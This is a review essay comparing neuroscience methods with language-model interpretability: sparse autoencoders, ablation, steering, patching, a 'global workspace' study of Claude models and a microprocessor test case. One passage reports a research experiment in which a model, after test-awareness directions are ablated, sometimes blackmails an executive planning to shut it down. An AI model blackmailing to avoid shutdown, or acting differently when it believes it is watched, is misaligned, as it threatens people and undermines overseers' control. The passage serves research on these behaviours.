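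It is much weaker evidence about the features. The later layers receive only the sum $\hat{\mathbf x}$, not the features that the SAE divided it into, so two dictionaries that produce the same sums get identical scores even if they share no features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found something close to this in practice. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the larger run. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

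Interpretable features don't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, either. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score highly on automated interpretability tests. The scores presumably reflect patterns in the text. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling a trained model's weights, and got mostly features for single tokens, along with others that made little sense to a human reader. Stability is a better check here, because most of the stable features disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

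A feature's effect on the model's output is stronger evidence, because the SAE never sees the output during training. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ran a larger test. They used the weights to find features whose directions pointed towards a group of related output tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their criterion, though that share depends on where one sets the thresholds. They then removed such features one at a time in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the associated token more than removing another feature of the same size did.

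This confirms that the features affect the output as expected from the weights. But removing any direction that points towards a token will tend to lower that token's score, whether or not the direction functions as a unit in the model. The test also doesn't show what the other three quarters of the features do.

### Results on practical tasks

If SAEs find the units a model uses, they should help with practical problems. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on one such problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the model's activations worked better than probes restricted to a few SAE features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

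Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on more than 100 classification tasks. They focused on difficult conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples or unreliable labels, and found no consistent advantage. This makes sense if the property to detect is already known. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation space, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it learns which direction to use from the labels.

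SAEs that score better on the usual measures do not reliably perform better in practice. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2025 with SAEBench, a collection of eight tests. Ghosh and colleagues ran the same tests on SAEs trained with different amounts of data. More data did not consistently reduce absorption or make features easier to describe, and SAEs trained on 1% to 10% of the data sometimes beat those trained on all of it.

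Those who still use SAEs mostly accept these results but think the tasks were the wrong ones. Kenny Peng and colleagues state this position in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The same group, for example, used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes a headline attract clicks, then checked them on other data. The reply is persuasive for discovery, and the base64 features are a good example of an unexpected find. But it holds SAEs to a lower standard, because a feature can suggest a good hypothesis without being a unit of the model's computation, as long as someone tests the hypothesis in another way.

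### Changing the assumptions

Another response is to blame the assumptions built into the SAE. Minimising squared error plus $\lambda\sum_i f_i$ is equivalent to finding the most probable coefficients, given a prior belief that each coefficient $f$ has probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda f}$. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, wrote out what this implies for a text of $T$ tokens:

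$$P(\mathbf f_1,\dots,\mathbf f_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda\sum_i f_{t,i}} .$$

The right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, so the SAE treats each token as independent of the ones before it. It also assumes that the first token of a text needs as many features as the five-hundredth. Neither assumption fits language. In the models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and describing the activations took more dimensions as the text went on.

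Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two perpendicular parts. An attention mechanism predicts the first part from earlier tokens, and only the remainder, the new information, has to be sparse. The predictable part tracked slow-changing information, such as which event in a story was happening. It also helped with garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", whose opening words mislead the reader about the grammar. Standard SAEs did poorly on both.

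Lubana and colleagues took the idea from computational neuroscience, where sparse coding had a similar problem with moving images. In 2009, Olshausen and colleagues added a penalty on rapid changes in a feature's strength. They paired the elements so that one number gave a feature's strength and the other its position. When an edge moved across the image, its strength could then stay steady while its position changed. Like Temporal Feature Analysis, this method drops the assumption that successive inputs are unrelated, but it smooths the code over time instead of predicting each step from the context.

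### Back to the brain

For years, neuroscientists have used language models to predict brain activity. Two studies in 2026 tried to make these predictions more informative by replacing the model's activations with SAE features.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used high-resolution scans of eight people who each listened to 200 sentences three times. For every voxel, they selected a small set of features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and fitted a weighted sum of them to its responses. They also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a sentence's words are. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the model's full 2,304-dimensional activations.

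The selected features fit earlier findings. Surprisal alone was enough to predict the responses of voxels that responded to sentences that are hard to process. Voxels that preferred abstract sentences responded less when a feature for scenery was active, and the procedure selected that feature for 156 of the 160 such voxels. The SAE's dictionary was ordered so that the first features captured the most general information, and the first 128 of about 32,000 features accounted for most of the predictive performance.

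Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that responded reliably to language but had no known preference. Ten features, several of them about people and relationships, described one group of these voxels. The researchers looked for the same profile elsewhere and found it clearly in five of the eight people. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels lay in a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that other studies associate with thinking about other people's minds. This result is more convincing because the researchers did not use location to choose the voxels, but they had no separate test to show that these voxels are involved in thinking about other minds.

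*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used brain recordings of eight people listening to 27 stories, and sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 sorted the autoencoders' features into types, and two people checked a sample. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, features concerned with meaning predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.198 for an equal number of random features and 0.304 for all the features together.

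Guo and colleagues then divided the meaning features into five kinds, such as emotion and spatial relations, and used earlier brain studies to predict which of five regions each kind should match best. They predicted 10 of the 25 possible pairings. Seven pairings were statistically significant, and six of those had been predicted, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Ratings of individual words for properties such as concreteness gave a much weaker match, probably because they ignore context.

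In both studies, the SAE features predicted brain activity about as well as the activations they came from. Their advantage is that researchers can name the features that predict the activity. Each name comes from the text that activates the feature in the language model, but a voxel that follows the feature may be responding to something else that varies with it. The first study used only 200 sentences, so many properties will vary together. Lepori and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which researchers write new sentences designed to drive a chosen group of voxels and see whether the voxels respond.

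## Intervening: from lesions and stimulation to ablation and steering

A feature can be stable and easy to name without affecting the network's behavior. To find out whether part of a brain or network affects behavior, researchers have to change it and observe the result. They can remove activity, add it, or replace it with activity from another moment.

### Removing and adding activity

Neuroscientists can remove activity permanently by destroying tissue (a lesion), or temporarily by cooling a region, which stops its cells from firing until it warms up again. Optogenetics is faster and more selective. Researchers use genetic methods to give chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins, then silence or excite those neurons with light. Microstimulation also adds activity, using a small current through an electrode to excite the cells around its tip. Hu and colleagues cite lesion, drug and microstimulation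 studies as evidence that face-selective cells contribute to the perception of faces and don't merely respond to them.

Interpretability researchers call the removal of activity ablation. They may set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs if zero would be an unusual value for the later layers to receive. To ablate a direction $\mathbf d$ of length 1, they subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

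$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h-(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf d)\,\mathbf d .$$

Steering is the counterpart of microstimulation. It pushes the activations along a direction, by an amount $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+\alpha\,\mathbf d .$$

For example, let $\mathbf h=(3,1)$ and $\mathbf d=(0.6,0.8)$, so that $\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf d=2.6$. Ablation gives $(1.44,-1.08)$, which has no component along $\mathbf d$. Steering with $\alpha=2$ gives $(4.2,2.6)$.

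Ablation leaves the weights intact and lasts for a single run, so it resembles cooling brain tissue more than lesioning it. But permanently deleting the unit would have the same effect on the output, because a trained network's weights normally stay fixed during use. In an animal, temporary and permanent removal can have very different effects.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. It can reach the answer 8 by reasoning only if it works out that the animal is a spider, a word that is not in the prompt. If the animal "makes honey" instead, the answer should be 6. An experiment on these two prompts would have four steps:

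1. Run the model on the honey prompt and store the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the web prompt and record the scores for "6" and "8".
3. Run the web prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation with the stored one. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from 8 towards 6, then repeat for other layers and tokens.

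One way to measure the movement is to let $D$ be the score for "6" minus the score for "8", and calculate

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{web}}}{D_{\text{honey}}-D_{\text{web}}}.$$

If $D$ is −4 on the web prompt, 4 on the honey prompt and 2 after patching, the patch has produced 75% of the difference between the prompts. When a patch at "webs" in a middle layer has this effect, the activation there must contain something that distinguishes the two animals, and later layers must use it. A patch at the last token in a late layer might work only because the activation there already contains the answer.

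Patching a whole activation doesn't reveal which of its contents mattered. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a narrower version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had estimated a direction $\mathbf v_s$ for "spider" and $\mathbf v_t$ for "ant", and exchanged only the strengths of these two. If $V$ is the matrix with the two directions as its columns, its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ reads off the two strengths, $\mathbf c=V^{+}\mathbf h$. The patched activation is

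$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+V\big(\sigma(\mathbf c)-\mathbf c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. Strengths of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Neuroscientists can't patch a brain this way because they can't record its complete state at one moment and write a chosen part of it into its state at another. A brain also never returns to exactly the same state, so they have to compare averages over many trials. Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt thousands of times from the same starting point, so any difference in its scores comes from the patch. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), write that swapping contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

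Even so, the results depend on the experimenter's choices. A 2024 study by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that the outcome of patching can vary with how the second prompt differs from the first and how the effect is measured.

### Damage and compensation

Silencing one part of a system also affects the rest. Timothy Otchy and colleagues examined this in zebra finches in 2015. As Hu and colleagues describe the results, suddenly silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent lesions there recovered. The rest of the brain could evidently produce the song without the region. Sudden silencing made the region look more important than it was because it also disturbed the circuits downstream.

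In language models, compensation can cause the opposite mistake. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads and found that later components partly made up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, varied in size between inputs. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and later components add 2 more than usual when it is missing. The score then falls by only 1, and a researcher who looks only at the output will underestimate the head's contribution by two thirds.

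The model compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed, whereas the birds took time to recover. Their recovery is closer to that of Hinton and colleagues' word network, which needed further training after damage but relearned its words quickly.

Self-repair can be stronger in models that use the same layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. When they removed a concept in one loop, later loops tended to reconstruct it, so an ablation had to cover every remaining loop. In another test, removing one direction had no effect but removing ten did. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part is irrelevant.

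### Relevance, role and organisation

Compensation can also help researchers see how the parts of a system depend on one another. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues studied an area of the motor cortex that mice have in both hemispheres. The mice had to wait before moving, and activity on both sides during the delay predicted the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, need the other side to maintain it, or be able to restore it in the other side.

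Briefly silencing one side disrupted its activity, but the normal pattern soon returned. When Li and colleagues silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. These results fit two partly redundant halves, either of which can hold the plan and restore it in the other. If the halves worked independently, the silenced one should not have recovered, even with the other intact. If each constantly needed the other, silencing one should have disrupted both. A researcher who silenced one side and checked only the end of the delay might have concluded that the silenced side didn't matter.

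Hu and colleagues use this experiment to illustrate one of their five principles for inferring mechanisms. Each principle addresses a gap between what researchers observe and what they conclude.

- The level of explanation is a hypothesis. Finding interpretable neurons doesn't show that a behaviour is organised at the level of neurons and not of circuits or whole populations.
- A system may represent information without using it. In a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.
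- A part can be causally relevant while its causal role remains unknown. Many accounts of what a part does predict that removing it will do harm, so researchers need to test predictions on which those accounts differ.
- Knowing the role of each part leaves open how the parts work together. The experiment on mice addressed this by comparing several perturbations.
- A mechanism may be stable at one level and variable at another. Some algorithms in language models stay much the same as training continues or models get larger, even when different components carry them out. Such a result can send researchers back to the question of which level to explain.

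Principle zero, which applies to all the others, is that every result depends partly on how the researchers measured it. Hu and colleagues don't expect a single study to address all of these points, but the list is useful for judging ambitious claims, such as the one in the study that included the spider experiment.

### The global workspace and the J-space

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory (1988) describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. A person can then report it, reason with it and use it for whatever task comes up. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version in which neurons with long-range connections form the workspace.

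In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported evidence for a similar division of labour in Claude models. Their claim is only about function. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the experiments don't show whether Claude feels anything.

The researchers started from the idea that people can usually put consciously accessible thoughts into words. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

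$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\mathbf h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\mathbf h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change to each number in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ would change each number in the final layer at token $t'$. They averaged these tables over a thousand texts and over all pairs of tokens in which $t'$ is $t$ or a later token. An activation's effect in a single text depends on how the model is using it there, while the average captures a more general tendency to lead to certain words.

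A language model has a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The rows of $W_UJ_\ell$ therefore give one direction per token at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses these directions to turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out $3^2-2$, the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output.

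There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that combine a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative strengths. This is sparse coding with a dictionary derived from the model's effects on its output. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and its contents were meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

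### Represented or used?

The clearest test of whether a model uses the J-space had eight short passages. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the strengths of "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
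| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Still detected |

The language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. A researcher with only the readouts could not have known which tasks did. The other two tasks must rely on some other representation of the language.

The information a task needs may not be in the J-space. Claude models track the length of a line to break it at the right place, but no number words appeared in the readouts while Sonnet 4.5 did this. Replacing lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties didn't change where the line broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

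The team tested multi-step reasoning with 50 prompts like the one about the spider. Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might change the answer directly if the "spider" direction contains some of "8". But swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer.

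Flexible use was less reliable. The researchers tried the same swap, such as "France" for "China", on questions about the capital, the language and other facts. Across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may represent such concepts elsewhere, or the J-lens may have the wrong direction for them.

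### Is the J-space the right object?

The J-space would not be special if another direction for the same concept worked just as well. To test this, the team estimated a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging the activations on prompts that implied the concept. They then split this direction into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

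| Part swapped | Answer changed as expected (90 prompts) |
|---|---|
| Raw J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values, so that later layers could not compensate by recomputing the concept and writing it into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared. This is strong evidence that the small J-space part carries the concept's influence on the answer, at least for intermediates with single-token names. The J-lens has no direction for a multi-token word such as "photosynthesis", only for its fragments.

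### Ablating the J-space

To learn what the J-space is needed for, the team removed its ten most active directions at every token over a range of layers. They excluded tokens the model was already likely to produce next, so the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of words. A wider range of layers gave a heavier ablation.

Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on prompts that need two steps of reasoning from near its maximum to near zero. The model also got worse at analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, a simple cipher and open trivia questions, and did much worse on them than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without ablation. Its performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar and extracting answers from a passage barely changed. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably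 because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

Anthropic summarises the spared abilities as including the recall of simple facts. That is hard to reconcile with the loss on trivia questions, unless the model keeps only the ability to recognise the right answer among several. The finding that automatic tasks survive ablation may also be circular. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, and they admit that they can't predict in advance which tasks will need it. Under that definition, the finding would be true whatever the experiments showed.

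### From effects to roles

One experiment helps show what a J-space direction does. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was then told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. According to Dehaene and Naccache, removing the concept's direction in later workspace layers made the model less likely to name the implied country under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country when asked, but made it name that country about five times as often when told to name a different one. The earlier representation therefore seems to help suppress an answer, and the later one to help produce it. Ablating the direction across all the layers at once would not have separated these two roles.

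An experiment on safety is harder to interpret. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers compromising information about an executive who plans to shut it down. It normally never attempts blackmail. When the team ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, points out that the ablation may just have prevented the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would have affected its later choices. Either way, the directions affect the model's behavior, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do so through an unstated belief about being tested.

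There is also some evidence about how the workspace is organised. The team told the model that a thought might have been injected into its activations, then steered it towards a concept such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials. This procedure closely resembles stimulating a patient's brain and asking what they notice. The researchers also identified a small set of attention heads that pass J-space contents between tokens. Ablating these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. How a concept enters the J-space is still unknown.

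### How general are the results?

The main effects appeared in several Claude models, but a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked on it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They reproduced the results on several tasks, including one on using English concepts to answer in other languages. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of errors in the replication. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. He was still persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens finds an approximation of it.

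The replication also shows that the result can depend heavily on the kind of intervention. In Qwen, several Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. Steering away from them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but ablating them had little effect. An imperfect direction may capture only part of a concept, so ablating it leaves the rest in place. Stronger steering can make up for this, but it also adds more of the direction's error and may simply disrupt the model.

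Erik Hoel objects to the method in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026). Because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on what a model says, he finds it unsurprising that they support verbal reports. This is a fair criticism of the experiments on reports, but it works less well against the experiment with the Spanish passages, because continuing a passage also involves producing words, and the swap did not affect the continuation.

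Hoel also questions the division of the model's layers into early processing, a workspace and output preparation. The division looks sharp in Sonnet 4.5, but an early analysis of open models by someone outside Anthropic did not find clear blocks. According to the original paper, the transitions are more gradual in some models, and Nanda's team found a less tidy pattern in Qwen. The layer structure therefore seems to generalize less across models than the effects of the swaps do.

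### The neuroscientists' assessment

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They think the J-space matches their theory in its limited capacity, its broad connections and its use in deliberate reasoning but not in routine processing. They are hardly neutral, since they helped develop the theory and Anthropic invited the commentary. But they also raise several reservations, and Anthropic's team ran further experiments in response to some of them.

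Dehaene and Naccache's main doubt concerned ignition, the sudden, self-amplifying burst of widespread brain activity that occurs when a stimulus reaches awareness. Activity from a slightly weaker stimulus dies away. The first draft of the paper did not show an equivalent in the model. The team then replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about the start of the workspace, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports a threshold, but Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated. They also expect different contents to compete for entry to the workspace. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately.

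Another difference was capacity. About 25 token directions could be active at once, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. But many of those tokens name aspects of the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The two systems are also built differently. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache ask whether the prefrontal cortex also uses overlapping patterns, and cite 2022 recordings that hint that it does. If so, the results from the language model would suggest a revision to the theory that inspired the search.

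The brain's workspace also relies on signals that circulate through the same areas, while a standard transformer passes information through its layers once. Dehaene and Naccache allow that a series of layers might serve some of the same function. Wang and Reid tested the effect of recurrence with two models that reuse their layers, and found a workspace in both. Huginn, which reuses a block of four layers, could report 98% of the concepts it had computed itself, but none of the 97 concepts that the researchers injected. The other model, Ouro, could report injected concepts. Ouro's training had required a usable prediction after every loop, and Huginn's had not, so this ability seems to depend on training and not on recurrence alone.

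Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that neuroscientists already use on people and animals. One is trace conditioning, in which a signal comes before an event such as a puff of air. People and animals can learn the link without awareness if the two overlap, but they seem to need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The theory's prediction came from experiments on conscious access rather than from how the J-lens works, so a full version would test the theory better than most of the comparisons made so far.

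## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows exactly how a brain or a large language model works, so researchers can't check the results of a recording or an ablation against the right answer. But they can try the same methods on a system they already understand.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscientific analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on that wiring diagram let Jonas and Kording record the state of every transistor at every moment, without noise. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and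 Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was slow and had no game controls, so they simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards this account.

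An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type retained information between clock ticks, and two others mostly acted as inverters, which output the opposite of their input. These types reflect the processor's design, but physically it has only one kind of transistor, and the types did not reveal how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor in turn permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. About 1,565 of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so a transistor whose lesion stops only Donkey Kong is not specialized for that game. If only one game uses a certain instruction while starting up, damage to the circuit for that instruction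 will stop only that game.

**Tuning curves.** They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain levels of brightness, much as a cell in the visual cortex responds most to a particular orientation. But none of the five examples they presented was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

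Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that assumed the transistors acted independently was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in populations of neurons and often treat it as a clue to how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Jonas and Kording averaged activity over patches of the chip, roughly as a brain scan does, and found rhythms that resembled brain signals but were only by-products of the computation. They then tested for Granger causality, in which one signal's past helps predict another signal better than that signal's own past does alone. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts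 of the decoder that work independently.

**Dimensionality reduction.** Finally, they described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six non-negative patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Researchers who found such matches in a brain would usually take them as a sign that it uses these variables. The chip does use both signals, but knowing this explains very little about how it processes information.

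Several of these findings were correct, but Jonas and Kording judged that the methods had failed, because none of them recovered the hierarchy that leads from instructions to transistors. The methods they tested included dimensionality reduction, the analysis most like a sparse autoencoder.

### Complete access is not enough

Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages that should make artificial networks easier to understand than brains. The chip study had most of these advantages too.

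| Advantage over neuroscience | Did the chip study have it? |
|---|---|
| Recording every unit's response to any number of inputs | Every transistor, but only three games |
| Knowing every connection and its strength | Yes |
| Having many copies of the same unit, so that one need study only one | Partly, since the chip repeats small circuits |
| Using gradients to create an input that excites a unit | No |
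| Silencing, exciting or rewiring any unit | Yes |
| Studying exactly the same specimen as everyone else | Yes |

Image networks repeat many of their units, which greatly reduces the work of studying them. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. He also values optimised images, since whatever appears in one is there because it excited the neuron, although he notes that the constraints used to make the images complicate this. The optimisation follows a gradient, which transistors that are simply on or off do not provide.

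Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene anywhere, so access alone can't be enough to explain how a system works. Lindsay (2022) draws the same lesson from artificial networks in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers can record every unit in these networks, so they can't attribute gaps in their explanations to unrecorded neurons.

But Jonas and Kording used only part of what their access allowed. Olah thinks the main benefit of having a network's weights is being able to read algorithms directly from them, as his team tried to do with the curve and car detectors in InceptionV1. Jonas and Kording used the wiring diagram to sort transistors into types. An engineer who knew what gates and adders are could have used the same diagram to trace which transistors form a gate and which gates form an adder. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026)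 attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do what. Jonas and Kording partly agree, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

### Was the test fair?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, thought the study expressed a doubt that many of his colleagues already had.

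In some ways the chip should be easier to understand than a brain or a trained network, because it is small, has clearly separate modules and always behaves the same way. But it is a worse subject in one important way, because the same transistors run every game. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program held in memory, so the chip has no Donkey Kong part to find. A trained network's knowledge is in its weights, so it is more reasonable to look inside it for a part that serves one task. Lindsay also prefers artificial networks as a test, because their units take weighted sums of many inputs, roughly as neurons do.

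Another objection is that the analyses were naive, and Jonas and Kording themselves call what they tested the "naïve use" of these methods. A better experiment would have run a program that only added numbers, and then lesioned the transistors. Neuroscientists can rarely do the equivalent, because even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement at once. Interpretability researchers can get closer by patching activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. The chip study is therefore weaker evidence against patching than against methods that summarise activity and leave the researcher to interpret the summary.

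It also leaves open how much a "satisfying" explanation must include. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds by requiring a summary that is both faithful and concise. This rules out the transistor-level simulator, which is perfectly faithful but summarises nothing, as well as the statement "the chip has a clock", which is concise but omits nearly everything.

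### Recovering planted features

Artificial data allow a more exact test because researchers can count how many of the planted features a method finds. Recent tests use far more features than the toy models of superposition did.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the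 most common.

This was a hard test. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, $k\log(n/k)$, is about 101, so even an ideal decoder might struggle with 100. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) left more room, using 768 dimensions where the estimate is 210, for 16,384 features with about 34 active. Its data was also more like language, because some features tended to occur together and others could occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

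Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1 to score each SAE feature as a detector of the planted feature it matched best. F1 is high only if a detector finds most occurrences and raises few false alarms. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with the correct labels. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because they assume that a language model always has more features than the SAE. The type with the best reconstruction, which picks features one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones left out, matched the planted features poorly. Its reconstruction improved when the planted directions overlapped more, apparently because it exploited the overlaps.

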